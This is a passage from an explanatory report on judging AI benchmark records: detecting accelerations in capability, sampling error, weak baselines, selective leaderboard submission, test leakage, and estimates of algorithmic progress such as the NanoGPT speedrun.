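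*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests how quickly its capability scale could reveal a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capability suddenly began to grow faster, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose at a constant rate. They generated noisy scores from these and estimated capability from the scores alone. They then fitted two connected line segments to the best models' estimated capabilities, with the date where the segments met chosen as part of the fit. They counted the result as an acceleration if the second slope was steep enough compared with the first.

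When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, the test detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Surprisingly, larger accelerations were not much easier to detect. Noise had a far greater effect, and raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated.

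The test is much less reliable when there has been no acceleration. In simulations of that case, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. One likely reason is that the test searches for the date of the break. With noisy scores from only a handful of leading models, the slope will often seem to change at some date.

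How much an alarm means depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose that the test always detects a real one. If half of all periods contain an acceleration, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.38}\approx72\%.$$

If only one period in ten contains an acceleration, the probability falls to about 23%. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further study, not to prove them.

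On the real data, the test put the break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This is just short of the test's twofold threshold, so the test formally found no acceleration. But a shortfall of 0.05 is too small to justify that conclusion, especially when the slopes themselves are uncertain. Reporting the ratio is more informative than reporting whether it passed.

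Other evidence supports a speed-up in 2024, but the estimated dates differ. Using data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimated that the index grew about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The same analysis found that METR's time horizons, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September, between the two dates. A fitted line that can bend but not jump may have to start rising early to fit a sudden increase, which could explain why the estimated break in the index came first. Epoch AI also notes that real accelerations may happen gradually rather than on a single date.

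### Comparing several curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test. It compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve that would reach infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early part of each history, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months of results, then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process. Testing predictions this way makes it harder to mistake noise for acceleration, because a curve that bends to follow chance variations will usually predict later results badly.

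Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several gradually steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it did so suddenly.

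The fourth measure, which used a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line gave the best predictions. This is possibly because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

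The three measures that sped up mostly concern programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check, and the report rightly warns against assuming it did.

Any record curve can seem to rise faster when companies release models more often, even if the underlying technology improves at the same speed. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with four versions of each history. For one version, it drew a straight line between successive records and took a value from the line for every day, so that a month with many releases didn't count for more than a month with few. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

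### Claims of faster progress in November 2026

Three announcements in November 2026 renewed the debate about acceleration, but they used different measures and different comparisons.

When Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the capabilities index, Bogaart and colleagues described this as above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. This rule compares a result with a forecast, much like the years-of-progress rule. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to data from the start of September, gave about 168 for the week of Fable 5.2's release. At 14 points a year, the model was about five months ahead. The trend's 90% prediction interval for the next record was roughly 164 to 174, so the score was at the very top of that range.

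Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, by five points, or a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate. A refit of the index had raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166, and Epoch AI also changed its estimation method after fitting the trend. That three-point shift is half of Fable 5.2's six-point lead over the trend, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. A single high score also can't establish a lasting change of speed, which would require later models to keep up the faster pace.

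METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) makes a much larger claim. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. METR used OpenAI's published history of this loss on its own code to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The rule is a ratio of two speeds, as in Ho and colleagues' test, but METR also compared the result with scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data. These would suggest a slowdown, so a sevenfold speed-up is more surprising than the ratio alone suggests. The models didn't necessarily become useful seven times faster, because loss doesn't measure the tasks they can do.

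METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. This is again a ratio of speeds, so it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Almost all of the baseline period comes after the break that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024. If the two studies measure roughly the same thing, this doubling comes on top of the earlier one, and progress would be about four times as fast as before 2024.

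The qualification about well-specified tasks is easily omitted. The headline of Linford (2026), *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, states the finding without it. Outsiders can't easily test the estimate with another baseline or set of tasks, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Crossing a meaningful level

A score can also count as a breakthrough because of the level it reaches, whatever the size of the jump. The Netflix Prize worked this way, with a 10% target. A well-chosen level has practical meaning that a jump lacks. For example, a client who needs a program to read forms as accurately as a clerk can use the first program that does so, even if it is barely better than the previous one.

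But the credit goes to the first result that reaches the required level, even if its gain is tiny. Suppose people scored 80.5% on the invented benchmark. D would have missed that level by half a point, and E would have been the breakthrough, with a gain of six questions in a thousand.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AI Impacts dates superhuman chess computers from that match. Yet the ratings of the best programs on standard hardware showed no ten-year jump around then. Steady progress was enough to pass the human level, as it will be on any test where the record keeps rising and the maximum score is above the human score.

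The choice of human group matters here too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* identifies AlexNet as the first competition entry to beat a beginner. But AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, while the better of two human annotators had an error rate of 5.1%. AlexNet was therefore a breakthrough if the level is a beginner's, but not if it is a skilled annotator's.

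A model can hold the record on many benchmarks and still fall short of a level that matters to an employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. This result is compatible with the evidence of rapid progress, since a model can improve very quickly and still not be good enough for a particular job.

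The study that the European Commission summarised, by its own researchers and three universities, goes further by asking for other dimensions besides benchmark scores. The researchers want to discourage work that only adds small gains and to identify work that makes AI more useful in practice. That seems a good reason to ask for other evidence, such as whether the method works on other tests or whether anyone uses it. Netflix's winning system passed the company's own threshold but would have failed on use. But the summary doesn't specify the dimensions or how to weigh them, so two people who accepted its conclusion could still disagree about whether D or G was the breakthrough.

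## Telling progress from luck, tuning and weak comparisons

A result can satisfy any of these rules by luck. Paper I set a record on the invented benchmark by getting four more of the 1,000 questions right than H, and H might well have scored higher on another 1,000 questions of the same kind. Even a large gain can mislead if a team tuned its system on the test questions or compared it with a badly built competing system.

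### Sampling error

The saturation index divided by the square root of the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the standard formula, which divides by the full number $n$. For a score $s$, written as a fraction, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

The errors of two independent scores combine as they did in that index. If two systems are equally good, their scores will differ by more than 1.96 times the combined standard error about 5% of the time by chance. The table applies this to the six jumps.

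| Paper | Gain (points) | Standard error of the gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| D | 16.5 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| E | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| G | 9.4 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| H | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| I | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Only D, G and H clearly beat the previous record, and the evidence for H is the weakest. Testing six jumps makes a false alarm more likely than testing one. A common correction for this raises the cut-off to 2.64 standard errors, which H does not reach.

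The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage, so a system that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. If it also tripled on the invented benchmark, H's gain would no longer be clear and G's would be borderline.

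### Comparing systems question by question

Treating the two scores as independent wastes information when both systems answered the same questions. If both find the same questions hard, an unusually hard test lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which looks at the difference on each question. If the new system gains $b$ questions that the old one got wrong and loses $c$ that the old one got right, the standard error of a small difference is roughly

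$$SE_{\text{paired}}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Paper C had 15 more correct answers than A, a 1.5-point improvement. The published scores don't show how many questions only one of them got right. If C correctly answered 25 questions that A missed, and missed 10 that A got right, the standard error is 0.6 points and the improvement is fairly convincing. If those numbers were 115 and 100, the standard error is 1.5 points and the improvement could easily be luck.

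Comparing results question by question can't provide strong evidence that paper I's gain is more than luck. Even if its system gained four questions and lost none, two equally good systems that disagreed on four questions would produce a 4–0 split, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

Language models add another source of error because they can give different answers to the same question. Wang (2025) calls this prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Testers can reduce prediction noise by averaging over many answers to each question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each score around 50% need to differ by 11 points for a simple comparison to be convincing. Either pairing the models' results question by question or averaging over many answers lowers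 this to eight points, and doing both lowers it to between two and four.

Some testers run a model several times on the same questions and report only the spread of the scores. That leaves out the noise from the choice of questions, so it can make a result look much more certain than it is.

People who compile result histories seldom have the answers to individual questions. But Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, C needed to gain about 3.0 points on A, twice what it did gain. D, G and H still pass, and H's lead grows to 3.2 standard errors, so it passes even after the correction for six tests. The rule comes from language models trained on similar data, so it may not suit older or more varied systems.

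### What a field without progress would produce

Suppose that many teams build equally good systems whose scores differ only by chance. As with jumps in random order, the $n$-th result then has a $1/n$ chance of being the best so far. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) notes that this holds whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the values are independent and come from the same continuous one. Adding up the probabilities, as *Extremes and Records* (2019) does, gives the expected number of records:

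$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\approx\ln n+0.58.$$

That is 2.9 records for 10 papers and 5.2 for 100, counting the first result as a record.

The invented history has seven records in ten papers. Without progress, only about one in 350 such histories would have seven or more, so the count alone is good evidence of progress if these were the only attempts. If most failures went unpublished, the count is much weaker evidence, since about 600 attempts by equally good systems would also give seven records on average. The size of the gains is more informative, because luck could not plausibly raise the record by 31.4 points, about 20 times the standard error of A's score.

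Luck inflates the best score in a crowded field. Suppose 100 systems would each get 93% of all possible questions right. Each system's score on this test has a standard error of 0.8 points, and the best of 100 independent scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors, or 2 points, too high. The record would therefore be around 95%, although no system was better than 93%. With ten systems, the excess would be about 1.2 points. H, I and J scored 93.0%, 93.4% and 93.2%, which is compatible with all three being equally good.

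In practice, the papers share a test set, so their errors are correlated. All the systems share part of their luck, and only the rest can put one ahead of another. If the correlation between any two systems' scores is 0.5, the best of 100 will beat the group's average on that test by about 1.4 points instead of 2.0. The expected number of records stays the same, apart from ties, because each system is still equally likely to be the best.

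A shared test set can also make false records more common. Teams often start from the record holder's published method, which may include choices that happened to suit the test questions. If a new system kept most of the record holder's answers and changed a few at random, it would have nearly an even chance of beating the record. Repeating this would push the record up without making any system better on new questions.

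In this model, if there is no progress, 29% of the first ten papers set records on average, but only 5% of the first 100 do. The share falls even though the quality of the research stays the same, so a falling share isn't evidence that a field is running out of ideas. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) examines the case where the values also rise steadily. The chance of a new record then levels off above zero, so a share that stays well above $1/n$ is a sign of progress.

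### Ten years of improvements that didn't add up

The best-known evidence that a field can keep reporting improvements without making any comes from information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected results from two leading conferences, one over 1998–2008 and the other over 2004–2008. The papers used document collections from TREC, a long-running series of official retrieval evaluations. They reported improvements in dozens of experiments, often claiming statistical significance, but there was little evidence that search on these tasks had improved.

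*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a shorter account of the survey by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, reports that the 108 papers used 83 different test collections, most of them variations on 11 originals. As a result, readers often couldn't compare one paper with another. On the 1998 TREC collection, Terrier, a free search program, beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

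Each paper could still report a significant gain because researchers chose their own baselines, which were often worse than the median system in the original TREC evaluation. Two methods can each improve a weak system by fixing the same fault, yet add nothing to a system without that fault. A significance test can't detect this because the new method did beat the baseline.

Few papers beat the best original TREC system either. That is a harsh standard, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, since the best of a large pool will have been partly lucky. But typical scores didn't rise, which the best system's luck can't explain. Scores did rise, though, on a task that involved finding key web pages on a topic.

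*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with 109 papers that used a 2004 TREC collection. Only six beat the best system from 2004, and the highest score was from 2009. A third of the papers used a baseline that scored below the 2004 median. The researchers then added five neural ranking methods to a strong baseline, and only one produced a significant improvement.

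Jimmy Lin, a member of that team, had started the argument with an essay against "neural hype", but he withdrew the criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), after language models such as BERT had brought large gains in retrieval. The flat decade was real, but it did not predict these later gains.

Weak baselines may be common partly because conferences reward record scores. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, blame poor reviewing and a lack of leadership for the many papers that report record scores but add little of lasting value. An author who looks hard for the strongest baseline may end up without a publishable result.

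### Old methods under equal conditions

Surveys of published scores can't show what the scores would have been if everyone had used the same setup. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) therefore reran the experiments in one field. Metric learning trains a program to place similar items close together, which is useful for image search and face recognition. Papers in the field had often reported more than doubling the performance of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006.

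The team tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 on three image datasets. Every method used the same neural network and got the same amount of automatic tuning, which used only the training half of the data. The team then trained each method ten times with its best settings. The table shows how often an image's nearest match was of the same kind.

| Image set | Contrastive loss, 2006 | Best later method |
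|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Online products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Newer methods helped on two of the three sets, but by only three or four points. Some of the very low scores for the old methods seem to have come from one flawed implementation in 2016. Later researchers kept citing its results instead of running the old methods properly themselves.

Newer papers also often used better networks. Before any metric learning, the network in one widely cited 2017 paper was right 48.7% of the time on the bird images, compared with 41.1% for the network used by competing methods. Most papers chose their settings by their scores on the test set, and many reported the best score from any point in training.

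A record curve for this field would therefore show some real progress, because systems with better networks do find images more accurately. Musgrave and colleagues deliberately excluded that improvement by using one network throughout. The curve would mislead mainly about the cause, because each gain would appear to come from the new training method in the paper's title.

Training involves chance, for example in the network's starting values and the order of the examples. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on five tasks involving images, language and proteins. They changed one source of variation at a time and trained each system 200 times. Redrawing the data caused the most variance, and different starting values usually caused less than half as much. The combined variation was about as large as the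 typical gap between successive records on Papers With Code.

They then simulated how often researchers would reach the wrong conclusion. When two methods were equally good, comparing one run of each produced a false winner about 10% of the time. When one method was meaningfully better, the comparison missed it about 75% of the time. So noise both hides real improvements and creates false ones, and some papers that failed to set a record may have had the better method.

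Bouthillier and colleagues suggest training both methods many times and measuring how often the new one wins. They count it as better only if the results are strong evidence that it wins more than half of the time and are consistent with it winning at least 75% of the time. With 50 runs, this reduced false winners to about 5% and missed improvements to about 30%. Companies are unlikely to train a leading language model 50 times, however. A company can show that its new model is better than its old one, but it has much weaker evidence of which change in training was responsible.

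### New photographs for old systems

Despite these studies, there is evidence that most record curves are not illusions. The best comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Researchers had tuned systems on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade, so the systems may well have become specialised to those images. The team followed the original procedures to collect new test images from the same sources, and tested old and new systems on them.

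Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Sampling error can't explain this, since the new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and a margin of error of no more than one point. But the ranking of the systems hardly changed. AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and the best system's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2.

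If later systems had mostly learned the quirks of the old test, their lead should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could nearly restore the original scores by choosing only the easiest ones. Whether the lead grew depends on the unit. In log-odds, it shrank slightly, from 1.32 to 1.20, and the corresponding lead on CIFAR-10 shrank from 2.08 to 1.82. Later systems may therefore have specialised somewhat to the old tests, but roughly nine tenths of the log-odds gain carried over to new images.

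The findings on metric learning and ImageNet are compatible. Recht and colleagues tested whole systems and found that newer ones were better, while Musgrave and colleagues tested one component of each system and found that it contributed little. A record curve can therefore show a field's progress accurately even when the papers that set the records did not produce that progress.

### Choosing which results to submit

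A company can also benefit from luck by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. The Arena let some companies test versions privately and choose which to release, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

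To see how much chance could affect scores, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The margin of error was about 20 points for each copy, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With the same margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

Real variants also differ in quality, and choosing a better one is a legitimate improvement. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and part of that gap may reflect a difference in quality. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing, but their results are hard to interpret because they give the benefit as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

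Selective submission can produce a rapid series of records. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model took it on the 20th, and another Google model took it back on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think companies were probably testing several versions in parallel. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which has competing models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because its logic doesn't depend on who ran it.

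### Practising for the test and leaked questions

A developer can train a model on problems like those in a test without using the actual questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, keeping the total amount of training the same. On ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, the model's win rate against a fixed rival rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. The Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks.

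The practised model is better at that kind of question, so this isn't cheating in the usual sense. But a record curve would show a large jump in what looks like general ability. It would be fairer to give the older model the same practice before testing both.

Leaked questions are a more serious problem. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include a test's questions and answers. Suppose that a share $q$ of the questions leaks at random, and that the model memorises all of them. Its score then rises from $s$ to

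$$s+q(1-s).$$

A copy of H's system would need to memorise only about 6% of the invented test to reach I's score. A copy of G's would need 30% to reach H's, and a copy of E's would need 48% to reach G's. Small leaks could therefore plausibly explain records set by small margins near the maximum score, but they are a poor explanation for large jumps. Error bars don't help detect leaks, because the model's advantage on the leaked questions would appear again if someone repeated the test.

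Keeping the questions private should help, although Akhtar and colleagues had too few private tests to confirm it. A company that runs its model on its own computers still receives every question a tester sends. Singh and colleagues point out that such companies can collect all the prompts Chatbot Arena users give their models.

### Checks for a new record

Each source of error calls for a different check, and a record that passes one can fail the next.

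1. **Is the gain larger than chance would explain?** The paper should give the number of questions and the standard error of the paired difference, allowing for groups of related questions.
2. **Did the older method get a fair chance?** The team should rerun the strongest earlier method with the same network, data and amount of tuning, and should choose settings without looking at test scores. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs.
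3. **How many versions did the team test?** Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and suggest a limit of three private versions at a time.
4. **Does the gain hold on new questions?** These should come from the same source as the old ones, and date from after the model's training if possible. Older systems should take the new test too, since a lower score may only mean that the questions are harder.

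A table of old scores is enough to estimate whether a gain is larger than chance, but the other checks need the papers' methods, the systems themselves or the teams' unpublished records. In the invented history, this makes C, E and I doubtful as improvements on the record before them. D, G and H remain, although any of their gains could still come from better tuning or a leak.

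## Separating better methods from more computing power

Even if D, G and H really were better than the systems before them, their teams may not have found better methods. Training an existing method with more computing power usually raises its score. Suppose D's team used ten times as much computing power as C's, while G's team used the same amount as E's. D still has the largest jump, but C's method might have achieved most of it if trained with as much computing power as D.

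Result histories rarely include the computing power used, so researchers have to add it. They can then track how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed score over time, or estimate how much of each gain came from extra computing power and attribute the rest to better methods. Both approaches measure algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computing power needed for a given level of performance.

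The cleanest comparison would be to run old and new methods on both old and new machines. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a test like this for SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. New solvers on old computers solved about as many problems as old solvers on new computers, so better methods had helped about as much as better hardware over 20 years. Running this test on large language models would be extremely expensive.

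### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020) held performance fixed and measured how much computing power later image networks needed to match AlexNet's 2012 result. The target was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The table gives OpenAI's figures in teraflop/s-days, each equal to a trillion operations a second for a day.

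| Network | Date | Training cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44 |

The computing power needed halved about every 15 months. The number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, only an 11-fold gain over the same period.

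The rate depends on the target. In English–French translation, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched one older system with 61 times less computing power and a stronger one with only nine times less. (The reductions also need checking. For a harder ImageNet target, OpenAI lists a tenfold saving, but the costs it gives, 17 and 0.75, work out at 23-fold.)

A more serious limitation is that AlexNet gets no credit for being first. If we fixed the target at 80% in the invented history, D would be the starting point, and only later ways of reaching 80% with less computing power would count as progress. OpenAI acknowledges this and thinks that new capabilities usually represent more conceptual progress than later efficiency gains do. Its figures also cover only the final training run, so a team that tried 1,000 designs to find one efficient network would appear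 to have used very little computing power.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented history of this kind is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces its rules and early records. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The loss is

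$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A loss of 3.28 means that this probability was typically about $e^{-3.28}$, or one in 27. The target matches Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Date | Time | Main change |
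|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's reproduction |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new way of updating the network |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention, a new software tool |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | several small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | many small changes |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | hints from a lookup table |

The contest avoids several of the problems with ordinary benchmarks. Times can keep falling toward zero, and halving the time means the same thing at 45 minutes as at 45 seconds. Contestants publish their code, so other people can rerun a record and see who changed what. They must also provide enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. When the organisers changed the timing rules in February 2025, they re-timed the latest record, which gave later records a fair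 starting point. Its time rose from 2.933 minutes to 2.997.

METR (2026) sorted the 77 records set up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster, by the source of their ideas. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted gave 3.0, and ideas they invented gave 1.6. These factors multiply, and on a log scale the imported ideas account for a little over half of the total. So contestants were largely catching up with existing research, especially in the first 20 records. A METR researcher did the sorting with the help of an AI coding tool, and another judge might classify the ideas differently.

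The size of a speedup was a poor guide to an idea's importance. Muon cut the time by 21%, and developers later used it to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. FlexAttention cut the time by 30%, but the contestant had mostly just switched to a newly released tool. METR defines a breakthrough as a new research contribution that others widely adopt, so it classifies Muon as a breakthrough and FlexAttention as a shallow or moderate change.

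### A fixed machine can still do more work

The latest record is a good test of what the contest measures. The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle while the H100 chips did the training. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) used the ordinary processors to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7.

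Brunborg describes the hints as a larger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. That is true proportionally, since the hints made training 6.0 times faster and the earlier records together made it 5.4 times faster. But the earlier records saved more time, 174 seconds compared with 33 for the hints.

It's harder to say how much of this comes from a better method. The idea is clever, but the new version also uses processors that were idle and far more text than the 0.73 billion tokens the early 2025 record trained on. The amount of computation and data can still vary when the machine and the target are fixed. This probably mattered less for earlier records. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI models to estimate the number of operations each of those records took, and found that operations and time had fallen roughly together.

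Different measures of cost can give very different totals. Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026) compared the $43,000 cost of training the original GPT-2 in 2019 with about $73 for a slightly better model in January 2026. Part of that 600-fold reduction comes from cheaper hardware. METR cites two other analyses, one showing a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware and the other a cost reduction of about 75-fold. In both, the estimated gain from needing fewer operations is only 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

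### What the speedrun leaves out

The speedrun covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its model started with only 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Leading models are far larger and go through further stages of training. According to the contest's own page, some of its tricks are unlikely to work at larger scales.

In the one direct check so far, contestants used the version from 18 October 2024 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. On the small model, that day's two records were 3.4 and 3.75 times as fast as the starting point. Much of the gain therefore carried over to a model 12 times the size, though the two comparisons used different measures of performance.

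The list also omits failed attempts, and the size of a contributor's gain can depend on when it is measured. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system of that name cut the record by 1.6%, from 96.8 seconds to 95.2. By the time its changes entered the official sequence, other contestants had already reached 92.1 seconds, and the changes saved 0.4 seconds, or 0.5%.

### Coding agents on the same problem

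The history shows what people achieved from each starting point, so researchers can give AI agents the same starting point and compare the results. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 tasks of this kind. In each one, an agent gets the code for one record and tries to reproduce the next, with or without hints about how the new record worked.

*NanoGPT-Bench*, which the AI company Intology published in 2026, tests agents on doing research instead of reproducing it. Intology tested Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch, which recovered only 9.3% of the progress humans had made on the same problems. The agents used most of their computing power to tune numerical settings and rarely tried new algorithms. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often but tended to avoid making them.

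Later agents have done much better on a related contest. It counts training steps instead of seconds, so engineering of the chips brings no advantage. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked for two weeks in the spring and together made about 10,000 training runs. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and the better one reached 2,930.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then tested 18 models without internet access, so that they couldn't look up other contestants' ideas. They started from 3,290 steps, and people had by then claimed a record of 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, and so closed

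$$\frac{3290-2726}{3290-2600}\approx 82\%$$

of the gap. No model found a fundamentally new method.

This 82% isn't directly comparable with Intology's 9.3%, because the contests and starting points differ. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising, which favours lucky runs. Still, the range from 7% to 82% among models on one task suggests that the older figure is a poor guide to current agents. GPT-5.5 closed only 8% of the gap here, although an agent using it had beaten the human record in the spring. The spring agents' access to existing ideas may explain much of the difference, but they also had far more computing power.

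Noise can easily look like progress here. In its July study, METR (2026) ran six expensive agent trials, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds, and then timed the agents' final code again. The improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but the most successful trial's gain was equivalent to about $3,000 of human work. METR very roughly estimates that a person needs 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain, so the most successful trial's speed-up was little more than 1%.

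### Splitting a gain with an equation

Few AI systems have a contest like this. For the rest, researchers can estimate how much extra computing power normally helps and subtract it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with its capability scale, using the equation

$$C=k\ln F+b.$$

Here $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is the number of operations used to train it, and $k$ is the return on computing power. Everything else that improves a model, including better data, goes into $b$. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to economists' measure of productivity, which is the economic growth left over after accounting for labour and capital.

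$k$ is hard to estimate because leading developers have improved their methods and increased their computing power together. Ho and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's LLaMA models, where the methods and data were the same. They had enough data for three generations, with four models in each, and the average $k$ was 0.168. At that value, doubling the computing power adds about 0.12 units of capability. They then used this $k$ to calculate $b$ for other leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year.

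To turn this into a saving, suppose that a model this year has the same capability as one last year:

$$k\ln F_0+b_0=k\ln F_1+b_1.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{F_0}{F_1}=\exp\left(\frac{b_1-b_0}{k}\right)=\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right)\approx 5.9.$$

So each year a developer needs about a sixth of the computing power needed the year before to reach the same capability. This decline is faster than the earlier estimate for language models, which *GATE* (2025) gives as a halving every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year.

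The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because $k$ differs between the LLaMA generations.

| Generation used for $k$ | $k$ | Yearly rise in $b$ | Yearly fall in computing power needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The plausible range is therefore from no fall to a 50-fold fall. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

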